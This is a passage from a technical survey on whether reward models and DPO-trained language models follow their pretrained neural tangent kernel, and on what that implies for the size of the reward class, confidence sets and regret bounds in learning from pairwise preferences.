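Developers can also apply the scale after training. *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) does this for image-generation models. It fine-tunes a model slightly, then multiplies the difference between its output and the reference model's output by a factor w. The paper reports better results than with DPO and explains them as kernel regression in the lazy regime. Long fine-tuning at large learning rates would take the model out of that regime. A developer of reward models could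 likewise stop early and scale up the change in every margin, choosing w on held-out comparisons.

### The softmax inside the implicit reward

DPO has another source of kernel change that the other two rewards lack. Ren and Sutherland write the effect of one training step on a log-probability as a product of three factors: one that depends on the current probabilities, the eNTK of the logits, and the derivative of the loss with respect to the logits. DPO's implicit reward is a log-probability ratio, so its kernel includes the first factor and changes whenever the probabilities do, even if the kernel of the logits stays fixed.

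If the vocabulary has two tokens and the model gives probability q to the actual one, the gradient of log q is (1 − q) times the difference between the gradients of the two logits. The token's kernel value with itself is therefore proportional to (1 − q)². If training raises q from 0.5 to 0.9, this value falls by a factor of 25, while the log-probability rises by only 0.59, a small part of the 10 that a margin of 1 requires at β = 0.1.

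The effect is weaker for long responses. If 200 tokens share the change of 10 equally, each log-probability moves by 0.05. A token at q = 0.5 then goes to 0.526, and its kernel value falls by only 10 per cent. DPO is therefore more likely to stay close to kernel behaviour when many tokens each contribute a little than when the preference depends on a few words. A scalar-head reward has no softmax, and the normalising constant cancels in the log-odds of "Yes" and "No", so neither has this problem.

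Some developers may prefer to impose linearity. *Tangent Space Fine-Tuning for Directional Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) freezes the base model and runs DPO on its first-order expansion, training only the change in parameters. This fixes the gradients of the expansion. But if the linear outputs are logits, the softmax makes the implicit reward non-linear, so the reward's kernel can still change.

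### Margins without a target and larger datasets

Training with the Bradley-Terry loss also has no natural stopping point. A model trained with the squared loss stops changing once it reaches its targets, but the Bradley-Terry loss on a correctly ranked pair keeps falling as the margin grows. A linearized model with more parameters than comparisons can usually rank every training pair correctly, so training can keep lowering the loss by widening the margins.

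Sasaki and Sato analyse DPO in this setting. They assume that the linearized model can rank all the pairs correctly, and apply a known result on logistic regression. As training time goes to infinity, the parameter change grows without bound, and its direction approaches the one that maximises the smallest margin. A real network would leave the neighbourhood where its first-order expansion is accurate long before that limit, and Sasaki and Sato acknowledge that linearization may not hold throughout DPO training of large models. However, the growth is slow. The margin on a single pair grows roughly as the logarithm of training time, so doubling the time adds about 0.7 to the margin.

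Their own experiments show how far it can go. They trained GPT-2 Medium on 100 pairs and recorded the average log-probabilities of the responses.

| Epoch | Chosen | Rejected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −247.2 | −258.9 | 11.7 |
| 100 | −280.5 | −334.5 | 54.0 |
| 1,000 | −308.3 | −436.9 | 128.6 |

If β was 0.1, the average margin grew by 11.7 after the first epoch. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a margin of that size means people would choose the rejected response about once in 120,000 comparisons. Developers rarely train for close to 1,000 epochs, but the example shows that early stopping or a penalty keeps margins small, not the loss.

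Larger datasets add to the movement. The main kernel experiments on RoBERTa-base used only 32 or 128 examples for a two-class task. Ren and Sutherland trained on 5,000 comparisons, a random sample from the training portion of a preference dataset, so the full datasets are larger still. If the gradients of the n margins all have length G and are perpendicular to one another, the shortest parameter change that gives every pair a margin of c has length

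√n · c/G.

Going from 32 to 5,000 comparisons makes it 12.5 times longer. Real comparisons share patterns, so the true increase is probably smaller. Still, results from a few dozen examples provide little evidence about whether a reward model trained on thousands stays near its kernel.

### Evidence from preference and reinforcement training

Ren and Sutherland studied DPO training on Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. They think a fixed kernel may be too strong an assumption for fine-tuning language models, and assume only that the relative influence of one training example on the others stays fairly stable.

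They checked this directly by computing the kernel for 200 images of handwritten digits during training. Its size kept changing a lot after the first 30 epochs, but the ranking of how strongly digits influenced one another stayed roughly the same. Computing the kernel for language models would have taken too much compute, so they tracked a lower bound on its size, obtained by dividing the observed change in log-probabilities by the sizes of the other two factors. The bound was fairly stable under DPO, but the kernel could still have grown. Because the bound concerns only size, it can also miss a change in which responses are similar under the kernel.

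Their other results match the direction of change that a kernel picture predicts. DPO lowered the log-probability of paraphrases of the rejected response faster than paraphrases of the chosen one, although it trained on neither. The implicit reward therefore moved toward favouring the chosen response even in new wordings. In the artificial test by Razin and colleagues, by contrast, implicit rewards ranked almost all paraphrases wrongly, which suggests that the failure is less severe on ordinary data.

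Ren and Sutherland also explain why DPO can make even the chosen response less likely. Suppose a model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, and a gradient step of size 1 on the logits pushes the third one down. The new probabilities are 0.83, 0.14 and 0.02. The second token loses probability even though the step didn't target it, and the most likely token gains. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. In their DPO runs, the average log-likelihood of the model's own most likely tokens rose from −113 to −63 within eight epochs, while the log-probabilities of nearly all the other responses they tracked fell. The effect occurs even in logistic regression with fixed features, so neither observing it nor explaining it is evidence about whether the features changed.

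Sasaki and Sato added up σ(−m), the size of the output derivative, over training for each of 1,000 pairs. After one epoch, the top tenth of pairs accounted for 11 to 12 per cent of the total in all four models, including Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. Such even shares would be expected if σ(−m) starts at one half for every pair. By the third epoch, the top tenth accounted for 52 per cent in the Llama model and 44 per cent in the Mistral model, as the easier pairs stopped contributing.

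The second piece of evidence concerns linearization. Sasaki and Sato calculated that at most 14 of 100 pairs determine the limiting direction for GPT-2 Small, and at most 11 for GPT-2 Medium. They computed these bounds from the trained networks' weights, and the bounds are valid only if the first-order margin at those weights is positive on all 100 pairs. The first-order expansion must therefore have ranked every training pair correctly. This supports linearization in DPO only mildly, because it covers only the signs of the margins on the training data.

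*Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) analysed the eNTK of Pythia-2.8B during reinforcement learning against an existing reward model. It split the kernel into the same two parts as Tomihari and Sato. The output layer moved faster, relative to its total change, than any other group of parameters. Tomihari's formula uses the kernel at the current weights for each step, so it holds whether or not the kernel changes. Tomihari argues that the error of each step is negligible because learning rates are small, but this supports only the first condition for kernel behaviour, since small changes to the kernel can still add up to a large one over thousands of steps.

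In supervised fine-tuning, training the output layer alone before the rest of the model can reduce the change in hidden vectors. It did not do so in Tomihari's experiment, where the output layer's overall size also hardly changed. A new scalar head differs because it has to be trained from scratch, but the result is a reason to measure the benefit of training the head first instead of assuming it.

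These measurements, like the small linearization errors that Nguyen and colleagues found after reinforcement learning, were made on policies. A reward model may not stay close to its kernel even if the policy it scored does. A short search of preprints in October 2026 found no study that measured linearization error or kernel change while a scalar-head reward model trained on comparisons. Methods that rely on kernel behaviour currently assume it. *ActiveDPO* (2025), for example, assumes that the kernel stays constant during training.

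## The set of rewards a fixed kernel allows, and how large it is

If a reward model follows its pretrained kernel, training can produce only certain reward functions. The argument's third premise is that the true reward is one of these functions, and the fourth is that the set is small enough for the guarantees to be informative. Whether these premises hold depends on the kernel's eigenvalues, which a developer can compute, and on the norm radius B, which nobody can observe.

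### From weight changes to a ball of rewards

Write r₀ for the pretrained model's reward and φ(x, y) for the gradient of the reward at the pretrained weights. If training changes the weights by w, the first-order expansion becomes

r(x, y) = r₀(x, y) + ⟨w, φ(x, y)⟩.

The tangent reward class is the set of all such functions with ‖w‖ ≤ B. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues draw the space containing this class as a flat surface that touches the curved surface of all functions the network can represent. The two surfaces meet at the pretrained model.

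The class is the ball of radius B around r₀ in the eNTK's RKHS, where the norm ‖g‖ is the length of the shortest w with g = ⟨w, φ⟩. If some weight change of length at most B produces g, then the shortest w that produces g also has length at most B, so ‖g‖ ≤ B. Conversely, if ‖g‖ ≤ B, the shortest w that produces g is a permitted weight change.

For the linearized model, penalising distance from the pretrained weights is therefore the same as penalising the RKHS norm. All weight changes that produce the same g have the same loss before the penalty, so the shortest of them has the lowest penalised loss.

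A value of B is meaningful only relative to the scale of the kernel. Doubling every gradient would halve the weight change needed to produce the same reward. *Bandits with Preference Feedback* (Pásztor, Kassraie and Krause, 2024), which studies a learner that repeatedly picks two options and sees which one wins, fixes the scale by requiring k(a, a) ≤ 1 for every input. In DPO the gradients are proportional to β, so a given reward needs a weight change ten times as large at β = 0.1 as at β = 1.

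How large B must be also depends on the ball's centre, r₀. In DPO, r₀ is zero, so B has to cover the whole reward. With a judging prompt, r₀ may already be close to the true reward, so a smaller B could be enough. A new scalar head starts with a random r₀ = ⟨u, h⟩, but h is part of the gradient, so undoing this reward adds at most ‖u‖ to the norm.

### The dueling kernel

Comparisons carry information about margins only. Let a and a′ be two responses to one prompt, and b and b′ two responses to another, each taken together with its prompt. Within the tangent reward class, training changes the margin between a and a′ by ⟨w, φ(a) − φ(a′)⟩. A comparison therefore acts as one data point with the feature vector φ(a) − φ(a′), and the kernel between two comparisons is

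k_D((a, a′), (b, b′)) = ⟨φ(a) − φ(a′), φ(b) − φ(b′)⟩
= k(a, b) − k(a, b′) − k(a′, b) + k(a′, b′).

Pásztor and colleagues call this the dueling kernel. With it, fitting a Bradley-Terry reward becomes ordinary logistic regression with a kernel.

Terms that depend only on the prompts cancel. If k(a, b) includes a term s(x, z), where x and z are the prompts of a and b, that term appears in the formula twice with a plus sign and twice with a minus sign. The 1 that a scalar head's bias adds to the kernel cancels in the same way, as does any term that depends on a but only on the prompt of b. A large part of k may reflect what a prompt is about, and that part does not affect what a model learns from comparisons.

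The dueling kernel of a comparison with itself is the squared distance between the two feature vectors. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, training can therefore change the comparison's margin by at most B times that distance.

Pásztor and colleagues prove that a reward and its margin function have the same norm if the kernel's eigenfunctions average to zero. Common textbook kernels meet this condition on symmetric domains, but there is no reason to expect a language model's eNTK to. Without the condition, the norms can differ. But any w that produces the right rewards also produces the right margins, so the margin function's norm can't be larger than the reward's, and any bound on the reward's norm still applies to it. With preference data, B only has to be large enough for the part of the reward that comparisons can reveal.

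### Information gain and covering numbers

The tangent reward class can have as many dimensions as the network has parameters. But T comparisons can reveal at most T of them, and a dimension with a tiny eigenvalue barely affects any margin. The information gain takes this into account. With K for the dueling kernel matrix of the T comparisons, μ₁, …, μ_T for its eigenvalues and s for a positive scale, it is

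γ_T = ½ log det(I + K/s) = ½ [ln(1 + μ₁/s) + … + ln(1 + μ_T/s)].

An eigenvalue μ far above s adds about ½ ln(μ/s), and one far below s adds almost nothing. Pásztor and colleagues set s = λκ, where λ is the penalty strength and κ is the sigmoid's largest inverse slope, which is at least 4. Because their learner chooses its own comparisons, they use the largest γ_T that any T comparisons could give.

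In *Neural Dueling Bandits*, Verma, Dai and colleagues (2024) use a closely related quantity that they call the effective dimension. It omits the factor of one half and includes every pair the learner could have compared, not only the pairs it did compare. With four candidate responses per round, there are six such pairs for every actual comparison.

Information gain is closely related to the covering number, which is the number of functions needed so that every function in the class lies within a distance ε of one of them. On T comparisons, the margin changes that the class allows fill an ellipsoid whose half-axes have lengths B√μ_j. A half-axis longer than ε needs about B√μ_j/ε points along it, and a shorter one needs a single point. The logarithm of the covering number is therefore roughly the sum of

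½ ln(B²μ_j/ε²)

over the half-axes longer than ε. This is close to the information gain with s = ε²/B².

*On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026) uses the same correspondence for RKHS balls. It also proves that the information gain is, up to a constant, an upper bound on its version of the eluder dimension. That dimension is the length of the longest sequence of comparisons in which each margin can still be badly wrong for some reward that fits all the earlier comparisons well.

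### An example with 10,000 comparisons

Suppose that T = 10,000, s = 1 and the trace of K is 10,000, so that a comparison's kernel value with itself is 1 on average. If all the eigenvalues are equal, each is 1 and the log-determinant is

10,000 × ln 2 ≈ 6,931.

If the eigenvalues fall as 1/j², the same trace requires μ_j ≈ 6,080/j². Only the first 77 eigenvalues then exceed 1, and the log-determinant is about 238. The information gain is half the log-determinant, which gives 3,466 in the previous case and 119 in this one. A larger s reduces both, and at s = 4 the log-determinants are about 2,231 and 117.

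Both figures are tiny next to the 350 million parameters of a small reward model, but this comparison makes the first one look better than it is. For a given trace, the log-determinant is largest when all eigenvalues are equal, so 6,931 is an upper bound for every kernel with that trace. At this bound, each new comparison adds a new direction, and the earlier comparisons give the model no information about it. The log-determinant therefore needs to be small relative to T, not relative to the number of parameters.

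The log-determinant also needs to grow slowly. If the eigenvalues for T comparisons fall as 1/j^p with p above 1, the j-th eigenvalue is proportional to T/j^p. The number of eigenvalues above 1 then grows as T^(1/p), and so does the log-determinant. Ten times as many comparisons would multiply it by about 3.2 if p = 2, and by ten if the eigenvalues were equal.

Freezing the language model imposes a firmer limit. If the hidden vector has 1,024 coordinates, K has at most 1,024 non-zero eigenvalues. The log-determinant for 10,000 comparisons is then at most

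1,024 × ln(1 + 10,000/1,024) ≈ 2,433,

and beyond that it can grow only with the logarithm of T. Ben Yahmed and colleagues give the same kind of growth, d log T, for linear rewards in d dimensions. A developer who trains all the weights loses this limit and has to rely on the eigenvalues to fall quickly.

### Eigenvalues measured on language models

The evidence suggests that the eigenvalues fall slowly. Sun and Raskutti computed the eNTK of the language model GPT-Neo-1.3B on 100 texts from each of six tasks. They plotted the eigenvalues against their ranks on logarithmic axes and fitted a straight line. In the notation used here, the fits gave p between 1.02 (for the entailment task RTE) and 1.24 (for Amazon product reviews).

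If these fits held for 10,000 examples with the same trace, the log-determinant would be between about 1,790 and 3,250, a quarter to a half of the ceiling, and would grow roughly as T^0.81 to T^0.98. The regret bound of Verma and colleagues is useful over long periods only if their effective dimension grows more slowly than √T, which requires p above 2.

The measured exponents also imply that the faster learning rate Sun and Raskutti expect is only slightly faster than their general rate. Under the general rate, a hundredfold increase in data would reduce error tenfold. Accounting for the eigenvalues raises this to 12.8-fold for Amazon reviews and 10.2-fold for RTE.

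The slow decay of the eigenvalues agrees with theory for simpler networks. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) cites a result by Bietti and Mairal for wide networks with random weights and inputs spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions. In that setting, the jth eigenvalue falls as 1/j^p with p = 1 + 1/(d − 1), so p is about 1.001 for d = 1,024.

Extrapolating from 100 texts to 10,000 comparisons is risky, however, because a single power law may not describe the whole spectrum. *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (2025) found that the kernel eigenvalues of trained image classifiers, measured on 1,000 pictures, follow an inverse-gamma law, under which very small eigenvalues are much rarer than under a power law. Sun and Raskutti also used the ordinary kernel on single inputs, whereas the dueling kernel removes whatever two responses share, so its eigenvalues could fall faster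 or more slowly.

Rahimi Afzal and colleagues reported condition numbers ranging from 9.6 for IMDb film reviews to 11,618 for CoLA, with 32 training examples per task. The condition number is the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest, here with 0.0001 added to both. Because the smallest eigenvalue is usually near zero, the ratio depends mainly on the largest.

The ratio is therefore a poor guide to the size of the class. With a ratio of 11,618 and s = 0.0001, the log-determinant is 9.4 if one eigenvalue is large and the other 31 are zero, but 290 if 31 are equally large and one is zero. The ratio also depends on which weights the developer trains. On SST-2, with the same three layers, it was 6,792 when the attention layers' query and value matrices were trained and 451 when their key matrices were, although accuracy was nearly the same (82.7 and 83.6 per cent).

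The two sets of measurements seem to conflict over which spectrum is better. Sun and Raskutti found that tasks with faster eigenvalue decay needed fewer training examples, and the predicted order was right for both their regression and classification tasks. But faster decay also raises the condition number, which is the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest, and Rahimi Afzal and colleagues found that a higher condition number went with lower accuracy. When they trained the key matrices, accuracy was 89.5 per cent on IMDb, where the condition number was 9.6, and 73.3 per cent on CoLA, where it was 2,320.

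Part of the answer is that the condition number mostly reflects how large the kernel is, while the exponent reflects its shape. Both studies also compare only a few tasks, which differ in difficulty for many other reasons. Neither measure accounts for which eigenvectors the target depends on.

### Intrinsic dimension and gradient subspaces

Other research suggests that fine-tuning uses few directions. *Communication-Efficient LLM Adaptation over Decentralized GPU Meshes* (2026) cites Aghajanyan and colleagues (2021) for the finding that fine-tuning has a small intrinsic dimension, which is the number of random directions in weight space needed for training to perform nearly as well as training all the weights. According to the 2026 paper, gradients lie close to a low-rank subspace in fine-tuning but not in pretraining.

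Two papers on fine-tuning without backpropagation report similar patterns. *AGZO* (2026) shows that the singular values of a single layer's gradient fall rapidly. *TeZO* (2025) found that LLaMA-7B's gradients from 500 training steps point in similar directions.

These results don't show that the eNTK's eigenvalues fall quickly. A small intrinsic dimension means that a random subspace is likely to contain a good solution, which can happen because there are many good solutions. The tangent reward class also contains all the other functions within its radius, and a confidence set has to rule most of them out. If a developer trained in a random d-dimensional subspace, the kernel would have at most d non-zero eigenvalues, so the class would be small.

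Low rank within a layer's gradient is even weaker evidence. For an input with a single token, a layer's gradient is an outer product of two vectors, so its rank is always one. But if 10,000 such inputs have perpendicular input vectors, their gradients are also perpendicular, and if those gradients have equal lengths, the kernel's eigenvalues are all equal. The similarity in *TeZO* could come from a component that most texts share, and much of that component may cancel when a model compares two responses.

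*Spectral Lens* (2026) comes closer to the eNTK because it uses a separate loss gradient for each validation sequence. The spectrum differs between weight matrices, so a result for one matrix does not apply to the whole network.

### Why the norm radius is hard to know

A developer can compute eigenvalues without any labels. B depends on the true reward. Let g be the vector of differences between the true margins and the pretrained model's margins on T comparisons, and let g_j be its component along the j-th eigenvector of K. The smallest norm of any function in the RKHS that matches g on those comparisons is

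√(gᵀK⁻¹g) = √(g₁²/μ₁ + … + g_T²/μ_T).

Because the formula divides by μ_j, variation along a direction with a small eigenvalue adds a lot to the norm. The table shows the formula's values for the example with 10,000 comparisons, assuming that the differences have a root mean square of 1 and lie along a single eigenvector.

| Eigenvalues | Log-determinant | Norm, 1st eigenvector | Norm, 100th | Norm, 1,000th |
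|---|---|---|---|---|
| equal | 6,931 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1/j^1.02 | 3,250 | 3.0 | 31 | 102 |
| 1/j^1.24 | 1,790 | 2.1 | 36 | 150 |
| 1/j² | 238 | 1.3 | 128 | 1,280 |

Fast decay gives a small log-determinant but gives most rewards a large norm. With eigenvalues that fall as 1/j², a ball of radius 10 contains rewards with differences of this size only along the first seven eigenvectors. If the true reward lies along the hundredth, B has to be at least 128. More generally, with eigenvalues that fall as 1/j^p, the norm stays finite as T grows only if the reward's variance along the j-th direction falls faster than about 1/j^(p+1). Slower decay relaxes that requirement but makes the class larger, so the third and fourth premises trade off against each other.

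Little is known about which directions human preferences use. Lin (2025), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, computed the leading eNTK directions of the small language model Gemma-3-270M on passages from simple stories. These directions aligned with parts of speech and other grammatical features, more closely than the principal components of the model's activations did. If the same is true of a reward model, a preference for fluent answers may need only a small B, while a preference for correct answers may need a much larger one. But Lin's kernel comes from a model that predicts text, and a reward model's kernel may have different leading directions.

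*Spectral Reach* (2026) gives a further reason for concern. It found that after a Llama model with 3.8 million parameters was trained from scratch, the training signal had shifted moderately towards eigenvectors with smaller eigenvalues. A pretrained model may similarly have learned the easy directions already, which would leave the difference from the true reward in directions with small eigenvalues, which are harder to learn. The evidence comes from a single text and a very small model that had not been fine-tuned.

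### Estimating the radius from labels

Verma and colleagues give an explicit condition for the radius:

B ≥ √(2hᵀH⁻¹h),

where h lists the true rewards of all K candidates in all T rounds and H is the kernel matrix of a very wide network on the same inputs. Their network starts with an output of zero. For a pretrained reward model, h would be the difference between the true and pretrained rewards.

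A developer can't evaluate this formula because annotators provide choices, not rewards. Verma and colleagues assume that rewards lie between −1 and 1 and that the smallest eigenvalue of H is at least some λ₀ > 0. These assumptions ensure only that the right-hand side is at most √(2TK/λ₀). With 10,000 rounds, two candidates per round and λ₀ = 0.01, this bound is 2,000, and it grows with the square root of T.

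Substituting the labels for the true margins doesn't help. If annotators flip coins and the vector t records their choices as +1 or −1, the average of tᵀK⁻¹t is 1/μ₁ + … + 1/μ_T. In the example with 10,000 comparisons, its square root is 100 for equal eigenvalues and about 7,400 for eigenvalues that fall as 1/j². Pure noise would look like an extremely complex reward. Replacing K⁻¹ with (K + λI)⁻¹ reduces the effect of the noise, but it also hides any real variation along directions with small eigenvalues.

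Even exact margins would give only a lower limit on the true reward's norm. The formula finds the smallest-norm function that matches the true reward on the sampled inputs, and adding inputs can raise that norm but never reduce it. A developer with accurate enough data could therefore show that a proposed B is too small, but could not show from any finite sample that it is large enough.

Theorists generally assume the radius instead. Pásztor et al. and Ben Yahmed et al. both assume a bound on the norm. Sun and Raskutti assume a finite norm for "purely theoretical convenience", to avoid an extra error term.

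### What LoRA changes

LoRA changes the kernel, and with it the size of the class and the radius that a given reward needs. The kernel for several trained layers is the sum of the layers' kernels, so adding a layer can't reduce any eigenvalue or increase the norm of a given reward. Freezing a layer removes its kernel from the sum, so the norm of a given reward stays the same or grows. For example, if the only two trained layers have identical kernels, freezing one multiplies every norm by √2.

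The norm of a given reward also tends to be larger under LoRA than under full training of the same layers. LoRA acts as a random projection and, with suitable scaling, its kernel K_L equals the full kernel K on average. But matrix inversion is convex, so when the inverses exist, the average of gᵀK_L⁻¹g is at least gᵀK⁻¹g. A radius large enough for full fine-tuning may therefore be too small for LoRA.

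LoRA also limits the number of dimensions, though not always by enough to matter. In the experiments by Rahimi Afzal and colleagues, rank-8 LoRA on the key matrices of three layers had about 36,900 trainable parameters. Half of them have zero gradient at the start, which leaves about 18,400 possible directions. This limit has no effect with 10,000 comparisons, but with 100,000 comparisons and the same average scale, it would lower the ceiling on the log-determinant from about 69,000 to 34,000.

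## Confidence sets and regret bounds from pairwise comparisons

If a reward model follows its pretrained kernel and the true reward lies in the tangent reward class for a known radius B, the strength of the guarantees depends on how far the comparisons narrow that class. Theorists measure this with a confidence set. Most regret bounds also start from a confidence set, because an algorithm that learns while acting has to identify which responses could still be the best.

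### From a logistic fit to an ellipsoid

Let z = φ(a) − φ(a′) be the feature difference between two responses a and a′, and let y be 1 if the annotator chooses a and 0 otherwise. We take the pretrained reward to be zero to keep the formulas short, so the margin is ⟨w, z⟩.

The construction begins with a penalized fit. The developer finds the weight change ŵ that minimises the Bradley-Terry loss, summed over n comparisons, plus (λ/2)‖w‖². The next ingredient is the curvature matrix of this loss,

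H = λI + Σ σ′(⟨w, z_i⟩) z_i z_iᵀ,

where σ′(m) = σ(m)(1 − σ(m)) is the slope of the sigmoid, which peaks at 1/4 when m = 0. If H is large in some direction, moving w that way raises the loss quickly, so the data leave little doubt about that part of w.

Now let w* be the weight change that gives the true reward. The gradient of the penalized loss is zero at ŵ. Comparing it with the gradient at w* gives

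H(ŵ − w*) = Σ ε_i z_i − λw*,

where ε_i is the difference between the i-th label and its true probability. (This is exact if H uses the sigmoid's average slopes between ŵ and w*.) The fit therefore has two sources of error: the randomness of annotators' choices, and the penalty, which pulls ŵ towards zero. If β bounds their combined size, w* lies in the ellipsoid

(w − ŵ)ᵀH(w − ŵ) ≤ β².

For any pair with feature difference z, every reward in the ellipsoid gives a margin within β√(zᵀH⁻¹z) of the fitted one, where β is the confidence multiplier. A developer can compute the width before scaling by β, √(zᵀH⁻¹z), from values of the dueling kernel alone.

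Suppose that annotators compare a single pair n times, that its margin is near zero, and that ‖z‖² = v. The squared width is then

v/(λ + nv/4).

With v = 0.2 and λ = 1, the width falls from 0.45 before any comparisons to 0.10 after 400. These comparisons also narrow the width for any other pair whose feature difference z is not perpendicular to this one. If z is perpendicular, the width stays at its initial value however large n becomes.

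Kirschner and Krause (2021), in *Bias-Robust Bayesian Optimization via Dueling Bandits*, use a multiplier that shows both sources of error:

β = ρ√(log det(I + K/λ) + 2 log(1/δ)) + √λ·B.

Here δ is the allowed probability of failure and ρ measures the noise. The log-determinant is twice the information gain, so a larger reward class gives a larger multiplier. Their learner observes noisy numerical differences in reward and fits them by least squares. For binary choices with margins near zero, the derivation above gives the same expression with ρ = 1 and K/4 in place of K. *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback* (2025) proves an interval for the logistic loss that is also a multiplier times a width.

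In the example with 400 comparisons, if B = 2 and δ = 0.05, the multiplier is √(3.0 + 6.0) + 2 ≈ 5, so the confidence set determines the margin to within about ±0.49. An ordinary 95 per cent interval from 400 comparisons would be about ±0.20. The kernel interval is wider because it allows for the bias from the penalty and holds at every point during data collection, even if earlier answers influence which pairs annotators see next.

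Before any comparisons, the same formula gives ±1.99 because it uses only the ellipsoid, although the ball of radius 2 already limits this margin to ±0.89. Flynn and Reeb (2024), in *Tighter Confidence Bounds for Sequential Kernel Regression*, consider only the functions that satisfy both constraints. They compute their bounds by solving a one-dimensional problem and prove that these are always tighter than the two most widely used earlier bounds. Their theorem covers numerical observations, not comparisons, but intersecting the ellipsoid with the ball is valid for comparisons too.

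### How kappa weakens the ellipsoid

The example assumed margins near zero, where the sigmoid is steepest. If one response is far better than the other, nearly everyone chooses it, and another vote says little about how much better it is. Kappa measures the worst case. It is the largest value of 1/σ′(m) over all margins that the true reward can produce:

κ = max 1/σ′(m) ≈ e^(2S) for rewards between −S and S.

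Kappa is 9.5 for rewards between −1 and 1, 405 for rewards between −3 and 3, and above 22,000 for rewards between −5 and 5. About 5,500 comparisons at a margin of 10 add as much curvature as one at a margin of zero.

A simple proof replaces every slope in H with the smallest possible one, 1/κ. For rewards between −5 and 5, κ is about 22,000, so the squared width after 400 comparisons is 0.2/(1 + 80/22,000) and the width stays at about 0.45. Reducing the width to 0.10 would take about 2 million comparisons. This bound is very pessimistic when most compared responses are of similar quality, because the true slopes are then close to 1/4.

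The constant κ can also appear in the multiplier. The ellipsoid in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has a squared radius of κ times a complexity term, plus 4λB². The complexity term grows with the dimension and the logarithm of the number of comparisons. With κ = 22,000, the radius grows by a factor of up to 148.

Without a separate limit on rewards, κ grows exponentially with the norm radius B, because a ball of radius B allows margins of up to B‖z‖. In the earlier example with equal eigenvalues, a typical reward needed B = 100, so the margin for a pair with ‖z‖ = 1 could reach 100 and κ would exceed 10^43. A useful bound therefore needs a limit on the range of rewards as well as on their norm, or a proof that does not rely on the worst slope.

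### Sets of rewards with near-maximal likelihood

Instead of approximating the loss by a quadratic, a developer can keep every reward that explains the comparisons almost as well as the best one. Let L(r) be the total Bradley-Terry loss of reward r and r̂ the reward with the lowest loss. Ben Yahmed and colleagues use the set

{r in the reward class : L(r) ≤ L(r̂) + β_t}.

The loss determines the shape of the confidence set, which is wider where the sigmoid is flatter. The ellipsoid in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* is a relaxation of such a set, and its factor of κ comes from fitting a single ellipsoid around the set.

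The threshold β_t still has to be large enough for the set to contain the true reward. Ben Yahmed and colleagues prove that

β_t = 5/2 + 60(2S + 1) log[N(e + log(1 + t))/δ]

is sufficient, where N is a covering number of the class of losses. This contains S but not e^(2S), so it avoids κ. The constants are nevertheless large. Their algorithm sets δ = 1/T². With T = 10,000 and S = 5, the threshold is about 13,800 even if N is 1, its smallest possible value. A reward function that scores every response equally has a total loss of only 6,931. After 10,000 comparisons, the set therefore cannot exclude the hypothesis that all responses are equally good, whatever the annotators chose.

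Emmenegger, Mutný and Krause (2023), in *Likelihood Ratio Confidence Sets for Sequential Decision Making*, avoid such constants by testing each candidate reward against a running forecast. Before each comparison, a model fitted to the earlier ones predicts the probability of each answer. The developer multiplies the probabilities that these forecasts gave to the actual answers, then divides by the same product computed under the candidate reward. The confidence set contains every candidate for which this ratio is at most 1/α.

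To see why the set works, suppose the true reward gives an answer probability p and the forecast gives it probability q. Under the true reward, the expected value of q/p is Σ p·(q/p) = Σ q = 1. So the true reward's cumulative ratio, which starts at 1, does not rise in expectation. By Ville's inequality, the probability that it ever exceeds 1/α is at most α.

For example, suppose that annotators choose the first response 75 per cent of the time and that the forecast already predicts this. The candidate that scores all responses equally gives each answer a probability of one half. Its log-ratio grows on average by

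0.75 ln(0.75/0.5) + 0.25 ln(0.25/0.5) ≈ 0.13

per comparison, and the limit for 95 per cent confidence is ln 20 ≈ 3.0. About 23 comparisons are enough to exclude it, plus however many the forecast needs to become accurate.

The forecasts can come from outside the reward class, for example from a fully fine-tuned network that has learned new features, as long as each forecast uses only earlier labels. Better forecasts make the set smaller without making it less reliable. If the set becomes empty, that is evidence, at the stated confidence, that the reward class does not contain the true reward. The guarantee assumes the Bradley-Terry model because it uses the exact probability of each answer.

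The size of the set is harder to predict. Emmenegger and colleagues bound it for generalized linear models, a family that includes logistic regression on a finite list of features. For kernels, they give less weight to comparisons on which the early forecasts are likely to be badly biased. Flynn and Reeb note that the resulting regret bound is worse than those from ellipsoids. Likelihood-ratio sets are therefore better for measuring uncertainty in data a developer already has than for predicting how much data will be enough.

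### Why regret grows with information gain

A confidence set can be built from any sequence of comparisons, including a dataset that developers collected years ago. A regret bound requires more control. It applies to a dueling bandit, a learner that chooses two responses in each round, sees which one the annotator prefers, and uses the answer when it chooses the next pair. Ben Yahmed and colleagues define the regret over T rounds as

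R_T = Σ [r(best response) − (r(a_t) + r(a_t′))/2].

The learner pays for both responses. To stop losing reward, it must eventually compare the best response with itself, although that comparison reveals nothing.

Most proofs follow the same outline. The algorithm chooses pairs so that the regret in each round is at most a constant times βσ_t, where σ_t is the width for the pair it compares. It can then lose much reward only on a pair that it is still uncertain about, and comparing that pair reduces the uncertainty. With slopes of 1/4, each comparison adds

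ln(1 + σ_t²/4)

to the log-determinant. The sum of the squared widths is therefore at most a constant times γ_T. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the sum of the widths is at most a constant times √(γ_T T). The multiplier β grows as √γ_T, so the total regret is of order

√γ_T · √(γ_T T) = γ_T √T.

This bound is informative only if it grows more slowly than T, since otherwise it does not guarantee that the average regret per round falls. If the kernel's eigenvalues decay as 1/j^p, γ_T grows as T^(1/p) and the bound as T^(1/2 + 1/p), so p must be above 2. Sun and Raskutti measured values of p between 1.02 and 1.24 on GPT-Neo, for which the bound would grow at least as fast as T^1.3.

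### Four ways to choose pairs

Kirschner and Krause proposed a kernel algorithm for dueling bandits that uses least squares, and claimed it was the first efficient one with a guarantee on total regret. Later algorithms use the logistic likelihood and differ mainly in how they choose the two responses to compare.

In *Principled Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2024), Xu, Wang and colleagues build a likelihood-based confidence set. Each round, their algorithm compares a response kept from the previous round with the response that has the highest optimistic chance of beating it.

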